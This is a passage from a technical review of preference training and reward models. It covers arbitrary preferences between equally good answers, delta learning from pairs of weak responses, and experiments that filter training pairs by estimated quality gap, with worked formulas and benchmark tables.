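Ranking good responses is useful only if one of them is better. Red and green are equally good answers to the request "Name a color of the rainbow", and a reward model that prefers one of them has learned an arbitrary preference. That preference can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose that red scores 1.2 higher than green and that the starting policy gives them equally often. By the formula for the optimal policy, red becomes 3.3 times as likely as green at $\beta = 1$ and about 160,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$, where the policy would almost never answer green.

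A reward model that outputs a continuous score puts nearly all responses in a strict order, even those of equal value. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) calls this oversensitivity. Many reinforcement learning algorithms compare each response's reward with the batch average, so the policy learns to favour some responses over others even when all those in the batch are equally good. The paper proposes separately measuring how well a reward model distinguishes good responses from bad ones and how well it recognises that responses are equally good, which it calls specificity. It argues that grouping the scores into a limited number of levels can preserve both abilities.

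The best-known test of this kind is the Ties subset of *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for reward models. The subset has 102 prompts, each with several correct answers and some incorrect ones. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the margin between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose the prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, and the model scores red at 3.0, green at 2.6, violet at 1.8 and the wrong answer, brown, at 1.5. The order is right, but the spread among correct answers is 1.2 and the margin between violet and brown is only 0.3. A policy trained on these scores would gain more by switching from violet to red than from brown to violet.

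In the original 2025 results, the reward model with the highest overall score, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, scored 81.2 out of 100 on Ties. LMUnit, a language model trained as a judge, had the highest Ties score, 90.6, and two Skywork models with 3 and 4 billion parameters scored between 67 and 68. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports scores of only 5.5 and 6.1 for smaller standard reward models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Ties has only 102 prompts, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

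Newer scores are scarce, partly because researchers often leave the subset out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) excludes it because its evaluation has a judge pick a single best response. That format can't detect whether a reward model wrongly ranks one response above others that are equally good. *EnGRICH* (2026) also uses only the other five subsets.

A reward model's score on Ties depends partly on its training data. Malik and colleagues trained reward models on two collections of preference pairs, Tulu and Skywork, and on both together. Among the models built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct, the best scored 62.4 with Tulu, 56.0 with Skywork and 87.6 with both. Combining the datasets also gave the highest Ties score for every other starting model they tried it on, though usually by a smaller amount. They didn't sort the pairs by quality level, so it isn't clear whether the additional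 good–good pairs caused the improvement. *ResponseRank* (2025) found that using the strength of annotators' preferences in training also improved Ties scores.

In principle, good–good pairs with evenly split labels teach a reward model that two answers are equal. If the network memorises the individual labels instead, overtraining should lower its Ties score. When Malik and colleagues trained on the Tulu data at a high learning rate, the Ties score fell from 40.3 after one pass through the data to 31.1 after three. At a learning rate twenty times lower, it rose from 45.5 to 50.2. Overall scores moved in the same directions, so memorising these labels probably explains only part of the fall.

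A coarse rating scale avoids arbitrary preferences but can also hide real ones. *IdeaReward* (2026) tests how well AI judges and reward models compare research ideas, using evidence such as peer reviews and later impact to decide which idea is better. Language models that had to give whole-number ratings often rated both ideas the same in more than 40–60% of cases, while the paper's own reward models did so in about 1% or fewer. The paper counts a low tie rate as a strength because the ideas are supposed to differ. A tie rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the responses were equally good.

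It is also unclear how much the Ties score matters for the finished policy. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their reward models to train policies with PPO. A reward model with a Ties score of 31.1 produced a policy that averaged 60.2 on nine benchmarks, while a reward model with a Ties score of 62.8 produced a policy that averaged 59.8. But these benchmarks mostly check whether an answer is correct or follows instructions, so a policy that always answered "red" would lose nothing on them. Malik and colleagues make a similar point about their tests in which reward models picked the best of 16 responses. Ties scores predicted the results of those tests less well than scores on most other subsets did.

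Zhang and colleagues avoided the problem in one of their two general datasets by hand-picking prompts for which one response could be objectively better. They excluded creative writing, such as requests for a good bedtime story. On the hand-picked prompts, one great pair beat one good pair by 3.3 points, while on the general prompts from LMArena, which they didn't filter this way, the difference was 0.3 points. The two datasets differ in other ways, but the pattern makes sense, because revising the rubric until one of two equally good bedtime stories wins can only add an arbitrary preference.

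## Comparisons between two bad responses

The difference between two bad responses may show what an improvement looks like. Preference training can use that difference because it makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, whereas a policy that copied the chosen response would write bad answers.

### Weak pairs and a stronger policy

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished 8-billion-parameter chat model. From UltraFeedback, they kept only responses from models that Chatbot Arena users rated clearly below the 3-billion-parameter Llama chat model. Fine-tuning the 8B model to imitate the remaining chosen responses lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. Training it instead with DPO on the pairs, which had the same chosen responses, raised the average to 64.5.

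A gain of 0.6 points is small, and other effects of preference training might explain it. The team ran a control with reversed labels. They had the 8B model and its 3B sibling answer 50,000 prompts, then trained the 8B model to prefer its own answers, which raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to prefer the 3B model's answers instead lowered the average to 63.2, and training it to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. The direction of the labels evidently mattered, even though the 8B model could already write every chosen response.

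The gains were larger for Tülu-3-8B-SFT, a model trained to follow instructions but not yet trained on preferences. Its developers had built their preference data from large models' responses, judged by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but generated the responses with two small models from one family, and always labelled the larger model's response as chosen.

| Preference pairs | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's average after DPO |
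|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | several models, mostly much stronger | 63.0 |

The best cheap dataset matched the original. Size was a reasonable guide to quality, since GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels in that dataset, and relabelling it with GPT-4o's choices gave a similar average of 62.9.

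These responses were weak only compared with those of the model being trained or those in the original data. GPT-4o gave Qwen 2.5 3B's responses an average of 3.98 out of 5, against 4.44 for the chosen responses in the original data. The 3B model also solved 77.7% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Many of the pairs must have contained at least one acceptable answer, so although the match with Tülu 3 shows that excellent responses are unnecessary, it doesn't show that pairs of two bad responses are enough.

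### How good the chosen response has to be

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models, to separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from that of the quality gap. The results improved as the average gap grew to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen responses helped until the model that wrote them was about as strong as Tülu, and made little difference beyond that.

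The paper concludes that the chosen response must not be much worse than what the model being trained can write. The evidence for this minimum comes from a single generator, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which averaged 11.4 points less than Tülu. Pairs with its responses as chosen still helped, but less than their quality gap would predict, so falling below the minimum reduces the benefit without making training fail.

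Only two of the 21 datasets harmed Tülu, and in both, the chosen and rejected responses were excellent. These datasets paired responses from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with responses from the 32B and 14B versions. During training, the probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses fell, which DPO allows as long as the rejected response's probability falls further. The team suspects that Tülu was learning to avoid good behaviour.

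### Why two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove that delta learning works in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers, and its true label depends on which side of a plane it lies on. A unit vector $\theta^*$ perpendicular to the plane defines it. The student and two teachers each use their own vector to predict labels, and the closer that vector's direction is to $\theta^*$, the more accurate the predictions are. Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between $\theta^*$ and the vectors of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher.

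Training makes the better teacher's label more likely and the worse teacher's less likely. When the teachers agree, the two changes cancel, so the student learns only from their disagreements. On average, it moves in the direction

$$v = \frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}.$$

The component of $v$ along $\theta^*$ is $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, which is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however poor both are. Mistakes that the teachers share drop out of the difference. Their other mistakes remain, and can reinforce the student's own. The student improves if

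$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0, e_v\rangle,$$

where $e_0$ and $e_v$ are the parts of the student's direction and of $v$ that are perpendicular to $\theta^*$. In many dimensions, two random errors are nearly perpendicular to each other, so the right-hand side is usually close to zero. For example, if the student is 80% accurate and the teachers 70% and 60%, at least 90% of such teacher pairs will improve the student once $d$ exceeds 2,000.

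The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be small. If all the errors in this example are exactly perpendicular, the student's accuracy peaks at 80.2%. Training also has to stop in time. With more steps in the same direction, the student's original knowledge counts for less and less, and its accuracy falls towards 57%, lower than either teacher's.

The proof assumes that a plane separates the labels perfectly, that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, and that the loss gradient stays the same size throughout training. Language models meet none of these conditions exactly. For instance, the teacher and student learn from much of the same text, so they may well make the same mistakes.

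### A direction without a stopping point

The team's experiment with bold headings shows the same problem in a language model. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 headings per response when asked to include bold sections. The team trained it on responses with fewer headings than that.

| Training | Headings per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
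| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation pulled the model towards using three headings. Training it to prefer three headings over two pushed the number past its own 5.9 to 81.1, with nearly every word turned into a heading. This was a great success by the team's chosen measure, the number of headings. A reader would have wanted the model to stop much earlier, but nothing in the pairs indicated where.

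The same ambiguity would arise with a separate reward model. Suppose it has learned to score a response with three headings one point above a response with two. The following three scoring rules fit that comparison equally well.

| Scoring rule | 2 headings | 3 headings | 6 headings | 81 headings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More is always better | 2 | 3 | 6 | 81 |
| Three is enough | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
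| Six is ideal | 2 | 3 | 4.3 | −799 |

The comparison shows that three headings are better than two, but not how many are enough or too many. A million more comparisons of three headings with two wouldn't help, because the rules differ only on responses that none of those pairs contain. A few comparisons in which six headings are preferred to 20 would rule out "more is always better".

The direction can also be wrong for one quality and right for the others. Qwen 2.5 3B is better than the 1.5B model on most benchmarks, but it is easier to jailbreak (trick into answering harmful requests). After training on 3B-over-1.5B pairs, Tülu's average score for resisting jailbreaks dropped from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the original Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1, so the prompts probably caused part of the drop.

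### Training on wrong answers only

Yao, Ding and colleagues (2024) had run a stricter test a year earlier in *Varying Shades of Wrong*. They discarded every correct answer and trained Llama-3-8B only on pairs of wrong ones. They chose tasks that allow partial credit. In the first three, a route through a network can be slightly or much longer than the shortest one, a puzzle with three blanks can have two filled correctly, and a biography can contain more or fewer false statements. In the fourth, a separate model rated how plausible each answer was as common sense.

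Judged against the partial-credit scores, language models ranked pairs of wrong answers correctly 55.3% of the time, averaged over all the ranking methods, where guessing would give 50%. The best method reached 70.9%. It had GPT-4o grade several answers at once and kept only the 10% of pairs with the largest differences in grade. Close pairs were much harder to rank. On the puzzles, accuracy averaged 63.6% when two answers differed by two blanks and 51.8% when they differed by one. GPT-4o was also worse at ranking its own wrong answers than those of other models.

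The team then trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 4,000 pairs per experiment. The table shows the share of correct answers before training, after training on the pairs of wrong answers that GPT-4o had graded furthest apart, and after training on pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

| Task | Before | Wrong over wrong | Right over wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles with three blanks | 55.5% | 56.5% | 78.7% |
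| Common sense | 66.9% | 67.7% | 71.1% |
| Shortest path | 14.2% | 30.3% | 26.8% |
| Biographies (over 90% of facts supported) | 2.7% | 12.9% | not tested |

Training only on pairs of wrong answers more than doubled the share of correct shortest paths, though this test had only about 38 questions, so its figures are rough. On the puzzles, these pairs barely helped, while right-over-wrong pairs added 23 points. Most of the remaining wrong answers became less wrong. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy better on average, but on the puzzles this did not hold in every version of the experiment.

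Training on pairs of answers to shortest-path problems also helped the policy on another network problem, finding the maximum flow, mainly by improving its wrong answers. The partial-credit score of the wrong answers rose from 0.11 to 0.33, while the share of correct answers rose only from 6.9% to 8.9%.

More accurate rankings didn't reliably produce more correct answers. When the team ranked the pairs by partial-credit scores, the share of correct answers rose by 4.9 points on average, compared with 7.0 points when it used GPT-4o's imperfect rankings. The selection of pairs with large differences may explain this. Training on wrong answers didn't help on medical exam questions or college science problems, for which the team had no measure of partial credit. Other preference-training methods did worse than DPO on the shortest-path task, and one of them, SimPO, collapsed in all six attempts.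 Geng and colleagues later got good results from SimPO on their weak pairs after tuning its settings.

### Later tests of the labels

The evidence is more ambiguous for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions to 3,500 mathematics problems from a 4-billion-parameter model and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter one. They compared all four combinations of right and wrong solutions.

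| Chosen over rejected | Average on science and theorem questions |
|---|---|
| Right over wrong | 57.26% |
| Wrong over wrong | 57.09% |
| Right over right | 56.72% |
| Wrong over right | 56.63% |

In mathematics, every combination beat the untrained model's 71.1%. Right-over-wrong pairs did best, at 73.0%, and wrong-over-wrong pairs did worst, at 71.9%. Even training the model to prefer wrong solutions to right ones improved it. Lee and colleagues infer that much of the useful signal lies in the quality of the reasoning and not in the final answer. But reversed labels would also produce a gain if DPO on almost any such pairs helped a little, so the 0.8-point gain from wrong-over-wrong pairs is weak evidence that the model learned which wrong solution was better.

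Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, checked their preference labels against an answer key. They built seven datasets by pairing responses from larger models with those of smaller models from the same family, three on mathematics problems and four on questions that require searching for information. Training on each dataset improved an 8-billion-parameter student model by 0.2 to 4.7 points. Yet in only 18–24% of the pairs did exactly one final answer match the key. In most of the others, neither answer matched. When only one matched, the label preferred that response about 66% of the time in mathematics and 85–89% in search.

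These pairs are closer to real bad–bad comparisons than Tülu's, although an exact-match test can reject a right answer in the wrong format. Pairs from another model family, ZeroSearch, lowered the student's score on one search benchmark by 1.3 points. On the search tasks, DPO also reduced the share of correctly formatted responses from 97% to 83%. Sun and colleagues restored it by switching to a method that combines preference training with imitation of the chosen response, which gives the policy an example to stay close to.

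*Olmo 3* (2025) applied delta learning at full scale to a family of open language models. It reports that further training to imitate Qwen3 32B's reasoning hurt the model, while DPO that paired the same reasoning with much worse attempts helped. The 32-billion-parameter version rose from 66.2 to 70.7 on a 2025 mathematics competition but fell from 83.9 to 80.6 on a test of following precise instructions. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reports that its model got worse when first trained on the same kind of pairs, then improved after the developers switched off a mechanism that spreads work evenly across the parts of the network. Because the chosen responses came from such a strong model, both cases mostly concern wide pairs rather than bad–bad ones.

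### Learning who wrote the answer

If one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one, a policy can satisfy the labels by learning to tell the two writers apart. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, give a formula for this shortcut. Suppose the better model uses some feature of style in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the worse model in a share $p_r$, independently. A rule that looks only at that feature then predicts the labels with accuracy

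$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, the rule is right 75% of the time, even though it uses no information about quality. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't make the rule less accurate.

The chosen response was longer in 82% of the team's pairs from Qwen3 4B and 0.6B, compared with 55% of pairs in a dataset with many writers and an AI judge. For another pair of models, a simple classifier that used only formatting perfectly separated the chosen responses to mathematics problems from the rejected ones. Policies trained on pairs from two models learned to predict the labels far more accurately than policies trained on the judged data, but improved less on benchmarks. One small OLMo 2 model gained 4.8 points when trained on the judged data and lost 0.1 points on average when trained on the two-model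 datasets.

This conflicts with the result from Geng and colleagues, whose weak pairs matched the judged data on a larger OLMo 2 model. Length may partly explain the difference. In their best dataset, the chosen responses were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones, so preferring longer responses was not a useful shortcut.

Using responses from more models helps somewhat. When Curci and colleagues used nine models instead of two, still without a judge, three of four policies improved more, though less than with the judged data. The logistic-regression example suggests why. Averaging the updates from ten unrelated pairs of teachers would raise the student's peak from 80.2% to 81.7%, because the useful parts add up and the errors partly cancel.

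### From policies to reward models

All of these experiments trained policies, mostly with DPO. None trained a separate reward model only on bad–bad pairs and then used it to score good responses, and such tests are hard to find. Whether each result also applies to reward models therefore depends on why it occurred.

The shortcut should also affect reward models, because the formula describes the dataset, not the training method. A reward model can learn to recognise a writer's formatting as easily as a policy can. Labels on pairs of bad responses should also teach a reward model which direction is better, since the Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Some of the labels can be wrong, as long as the mistakes don't consistently favour something irrelevant.

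The harm from pairs of excellent responses probably doesn't carry over to reward models. It seems to have come from DPO lowering the probability of good answers, and a reward model's scores are not the probabilities of generating responses. The minimum quality for the chosen response also applies only to policies, because it depends on how well the model being trained already writes.

The least certain point is whether the benchmark gains mean that a reward model would score good answers accurately. Llama-3.1-8B could already write better answers than those in its training pairs, and a small push may have been enough to make them more common. A reward model built from the same network might similarly extend what it learned about quality to better answers. It might also extend the wrong pattern, as in the heading experiment, or fail to recognise a good response at all, as Anthropic's red-team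 data left its reward model unable to recognise a skilful reply to a harmful request.

Razin and colleagues define accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen response scores higher, with half credit for a tie. The usual accuracy test wouldn't reveal the problem if its pairs also compared only bad responses, because a reward model could order every pair of wrong answers correctly and still score the right answer below them all.

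Comparisons between two bad responses matter most for hard prompts, where the policy's samples may all be wrong. A reward model trained on those samples could favour the attempts closest to correct and help the policy reach its first correct answers. The reward model would also need some comparisons between right and wrong answers, or labels marking which answers are acceptable, to score correct answers properly.

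## Experiments that sort training pairs by quality gap

If close pairs harm a reward model, leaving them out of the training data should improve it. Several teams have tested this by sorting a preference dataset by quality gap and training models on different parts of it. The true gaps in a public dataset are unknown, so the teams estimated them, usually from a reward model's scores. Most found that pairs with low estimated gaps were useless or harmful. But these studies use "low gap" in two senses, and only one refers to close pairs.

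Suppose a reward model scores one response at 3 and another at 1. The unsigned gap is 2, whichever response the annotator chose. The signed gap is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, so it is +2 if the annotator agreed with the reward model and −2 otherwise. Ranking pairs from largest to smallest unsigned gap puts close pairs last. Ranking them by signed gap puts close pairs somewhere in the middle, and wide pairs whose labels contradict the reward model last.

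### Training on one tenth at a time

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, sorted Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data by signed gap, the chosen response's reward score minus the rejected one's. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders and averaged the ten gaps for each pair. The average was almost exactly zero for a pair in which a user wanted help with a running routine and both responses asked what the user had in mind. It was 9.2 for a pair in which a user asked for a singer's home address, the chosen response refused, and the rejected one supplied an address. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs.

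The team then had GPT-4 relabel the validation set, which the ten models hadn't trained on, and compared its choices with the original labels.

| Group of 500 validation pairs | GPT-4's agreement with the original labels |
|---|---|
| Lowest signed gaps | 16.4% |
| Signed gaps near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest signed gaps | 95.6% |

If the responses in the lowest group had been about equally good, GPT-4 would have agreed with roughly half of the labels. It disagreed with more than four-fifths of them, so most of these pairs probably have a clear difference in quality and a label that favors the worse response. The close pairs are in the middle group. Under the Bradley–Terry model, agreement of 54.4% corresponds to a gap of 0.18, if GPT-4 always identifies the better response.

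Next, the team divided the training data into tenths by signed gap and trained a reward model from scratch on each. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set. Those trained on the next two were about 50% accurate, and those trained on the other six were useful. The model trained on the tenth with the widest gaps was not the best. Its training loss fell quickly to zero while its validation loss rose, and the team suspects that it had learned surface patterns.

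Most of the harmful pairs were therefore not close ones. The models learned nothing measurable from the close pairs, but each was trained on only a tenth of the data. Labels on very close pairs carry so little information that training on so few of them could leave a model near chance even if every label were an honest judgement.

Training on a single tenth of the data also can't show what close pairs add to the rest, but a second experiment comes closer. The team started with the pairs that had the widest gaps, then added progressively closer ones, retraining the model each time. As long as the data contained no wrong labels, validation accuracy didn't decline with further training. When the team started with the closest pairs instead, the model needed a lot of good data to overcome the early damage.

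### Reversed labels without careless annotators

Sorting by signed gap would produce a harmful lowest fifth even if no annotator made a mistake, although Wang and colleagues describe that fifth as incorrect data. Suppose all pairs are equally close, with a true gap of 1, and annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. They pick the better response 73% of the time and the worse one 27% of the time. An accurate reward model gives the first group of pairs a signed gap of +1 and the second a gap of −1. The lowest fifth then consists entirely of labels that favour the worse response, and a model trained on it alone would learn to score worse responses higher.

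Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed 63% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 1.1. At that gap, 25% of labels would favour the worse response, and the ten models gave a negative gap to roughly the same share of pairs in Anthropic's data. The match may be a coincidence, since real gaps vary and some annotators are careless, but a negative gap is only weak evidence of a mistake.

Removing honest minority choices also makes the reward model overestimate the gap between responses, because it estimates the gap from how often those choices occur. If a developer drops the lowest fifth of the labels in this example, the better response wins 91% of those that remain, and the estimated gap grows from 1 to about 2.4. The model still ranks the responses correctly, but it becomes overconfident.

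*Clean First, Align Later* (2025) reviews 13 methods of cleaning preference data. The methods use an AI judge, a reward model or a simpler rule to find unreliable pairs, then typically remove them or flip their labels. Flipping can correct a mistake, but when the two responses are equal in quality, it only replaces one arbitrary label with another.

Another complication is that the ten reward models scored pairs from their own training data. If a model memorises the label of a tie, it gives the chosen response a higher score, which ranks the tie among pairs with wider quality gaps. Averaging the ten models removes the effect of training order but not of memorisation, because all ten trained on the same labels. They did not train on the validation pairs, so the groups of validation pairs separate ties from wide pairs more cleanly than the tenths of the training data do.

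### Keeping only the widest pairs

Sorting pairs by their unsigned gap seems to keep the labels from affecting which pairs are selected. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* trained a reward model on Anthropic's data and used it to estimate the unsigned gap of every pair. It then trained new reward models on the pairs with the widest gaps, keeping between 40% and 90% of all pairs, and trained others on random subsets of the same sizes for comparison.

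They first checked whether the estimated gap predicts how consistently a judge will choose. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each of 512 training pairs 12 times. In the fifth of pairs with the widest gaps, it made the same choice all 12 times for more than half of them and agreed with 83% of the original labels. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, it made the same choice every time for fewer than 40% and agreed with less than half of the labels. With only about 100 pairs in each fifth, that last agreement rate is roughly what one would expect if the responses were tied.

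The new reward models were about equally accurate on the test set, whether they trained on wide pairs, random pairs or the full dataset. The paper's evidence of improvement is "calibrated accuracy", the average probability that a model assigns to the chosen response. Calibrated accuracy rose as the researchers kept fewer and wider pairs, and fell when they kept fewer random ones.

Calibrated accuracy can rise without any improvement in the ranking. For example, a reward model might rank 70% of test pairs correctly and give every pair a score difference of 1. It would then assign the chosen response a probability of 73% in the pairs it ranks correctly and 27% in the others, an average of 59%. Tripling every score would raise the average to 68%, but the model would still get the same pairs wrong. The higher calibrated accuracy could therefore come from greater confidence alone.

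The results for policies are more impressive. The table shows the share of test prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the policy's response over the chosen response in the dataset.

| Starting model and training method | All pairs | Best random subset | Best subset of wide pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA 3B, reward model and PPO | 64.8% | 61.5% | 69.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, reward model and PPO | 80.1% | 80.5% | 89.8% |
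| Mistral 7B, reward model and PPO | 64.3% | 68.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, DPO | 66.8% | 62.2% | 73.6% |

The researchers reported the best of several subset sizes, which inflates the scores for both kinds of subset but not for the full dataset. For Mistral, a random 60% of the pairs appeared to beat the full dataset by 4.5 points. The fairer comparison is between the last two columns, where wide pairs are ahead by 6 to 11 points. With 512 test prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 2 to 3 points, so the gain is probably real.

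Some of the gain could come from stronger optimisation. The filtered reward models ranked test pairs no better than the others, but they gave more extreme scores. In the formula for the optimal policy, doubling every reward has the same effect as halving $\beta$, the strength of the KL penalty. Unless training rescales the rewards, more extreme scores therefore move the policy further from its starting point. A developer might get the same gain from the full dataset by lowering $\beta$.

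*Less is More* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) offers a theoretical explanation for the change in scale. Random label errors shrink a reward model's estimated parameters towards zero, and selecting pairs with wide measured gaps inflates them again. This argument is about the size of the parameters, so it doesn't by itself imply that the model ranks responses better.

Memorisation can also make an unsigned filter depend on the labels. Suppose the true gap in a pair is 2, and memorising a label moves the estimated gap by 1 in the label's direction. The estimate is then 3 with a correct label and 1 with a reversed one, so a filter that keeps estimates above 2 would keep the pair only if its label were correct. The filter may therefore have removed wrong labels and honest minority choices along with close pairs. It would still keep a reversed label on a pair with a very wide gap.

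### An error in the argument for the filter

The same paper also offers a mathematical argument for wide pairs. It compares the loss from a single label with the expected loss over many labels of the same pair. Let $d$ be the score of the first response minus the score of the second, and let $p$ be the probability that an annotator prefers the first. If the recorded label favours the first response, the expected loss minus the actual loss is

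$$\big[-p\ln\sigma(d)-(1-p)\ln(1-\sigma(d))\big]-\big[-\ln\sigma(d)\big]=(1-p)\,d.$$

Squaring this and averaging over the dataset gives a mean squared error of $E[(1-p)^2d^2]$. The paper instead arrives at

$$\big[\mathrm{Var}(p)+(E[p]-1)^2\big]\times E[d^2],$$

which equals $E[(1-p)^2]\times E[d^2]$. It then argues that the error is small when $p$ is high and varies little, so developers should keep pairs with wide and consistent gaps.

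The average of a product equals the product of the averages only if the two factors are uncorrelated. Here both factors depend on the gap, since the paper sets $p=\sigma(d)$. As the gap widens, $d^2$ grows while $(1-p)^2$ shrinks.

If half the pairs in a dataset are exact ties and half have a gap of 5, the correct average error is 0.00056, but the split formula gives 1.56, about 2,800 times as much. Removing the ties doubles the correct average to 0.0011, because the ties contributed no error, but under the split formula the average falls from 1.56 to 0.0011.

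The table shows how much a single pair contributes without the split. The second column uses the paper's assumption that the label favours the better response. The last column also includes labels that favour the worse one, weighted by how often annotators would choose it.

| Gap | Squared error if the better response wins | Squared error averaged over both labels |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.010 |
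| 1 | 0.072 | 0.20 |
| 1.3 | 0.078 | 0.28 |
| 2.4 | 0.040 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.001 | 0.17 |

The error in the second column is largest at a gap of about 1.3. The last column, $d^2p(1-p)$, equals the information in a label in the one-parameter model. A developer who tried to minimise the error in the second column would discard the most informative comparisons.

Ties can still do harm because their labels add noise to training. A sound argument for wide pairs could start from that noise, but it would have to weigh the noise against the information. The paper's formula doesn't do this, though the experimental results don't depend on the derivation.

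### Sorted pairs in direct preference optimisation

Most studies of sorted pairs train a policy with DPO. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* divided UltraFeedback into three tiers by the gap between the two responses' ratings, which come from a language model, and trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 random pairs from each tier. Policies trained on wider gaps had higher win rates, and their training loss fell faster. The samples were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain these differences. About half of UltraFeedback's pairs differ by less than one rating point, so discarding close pairs would shrink the dataset considerably.

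Deng and colleagues separated pairs of similar quality from pairs whose labels the measured reward contradicted. They trained Llama-3.2-3B separately on the 2,000 pairs with the highest signed reward gaps, 2,000 with gaps near zero, and the 2,000 with the lowest. In one version they measured the gaps with an independent reward model, and in another with the implicit reward of a small DPO policy. GPT-4 judged the resulting policies.

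| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic's dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Reward model: highest gaps | 66.3% | 82.3% | 91.2% |
| Reward model: near zero | 42.0% | 76.5% | 73.3% |
| Reward model: lowest gaps | 22.0% | 69.8% | 25.8% |
| Implicit reward: highest gaps | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Implicit reward: near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
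| Implicit reward: lowest gaps | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with gaps near zero did 3 to 10 points worse than random pairs, while pairs with the lowest gaps did 14 to 57 points worse. This resembles the pattern in Wang and colleagues' reward models, where the contradicted labels also did the most damage. Close pairs were still a poor choice for a training set of 2,000 pairs. Pairs with the widest gaps weren't always best either. On the Reddit summaries, pairs with the highest implicit gaps did worse than both random pairs and pairs with gaps near zero.

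The two measures of the gap were only weakly correlated. Some pairs with high implicit gaps had strongly negative gaps when measured with the reward model. A pair that counts as close in one study may therefore count as wide in another.

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, measured the difficulty of each preference pair using only models that had not trained on it. They split the data in half, trained a DPO policy on each half, and measured its loss on the other half. They did this for three different splits and averaged each pair's losses. Different runs learned the pairs in a very consistent order, so difficulty seems to be partly a property of the pair.

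Removing the most difficult 40% or 50% of the pairs improved four policies of 7 to 9 billion parameters on two datasets. On UltraFeedback, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. However, difficulty here is measured by loss, which is another signed measure. A pair's loss exceeds 0.69 only if the policy's implicit reward is higher for the rejected response, so the most difficult pairs may include many wrong labels.

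Gao and colleagues tested whether wrong labels explained the harm from difficult pairs by flipping the labels of the most difficult 40%, which didn't help. They conclude that wrong labels weren't the main cause and that these pairs were too hard for the models. But the test rules out only the possibility that most of those labels were wrong. If 40% of them were wrong, flipping them all would leave 60% wrong. The team also ran the test on Argilla-7k, a small and unusually clean dataset. Difficult pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels. In a separate test on UltraFeedback, the team flipped the labels that a reward model identified as mistakes, and length-adjusted win rates rose by less than one point.

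The best evidence that difficulty depends on the learner comes from three sizes of Qwen 2.5. The share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter model. A fixed rule for discarding difficult pairs would therefore throw away more useful data as models grow. Gao and colleagues validated their principle only for DPO.

The gains Gao and colleagues reported have not held up well elsewhere. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reran their method on UltraFeedback with a newer judge. It raised Llama-3-8B's raw win rate from 16.8% with ordinary DPO to 30.4%, but its length-adjusted win rate was 8.9%, slightly below DPO's 9.4%. Much of the raw gain may therefore have come from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge the method tends to produce. On a version of Llama-3-8B that could already follow instructions,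 the method's length-adjusted win rate was only 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary DPO.

### Imitating the chosen response of a close pair

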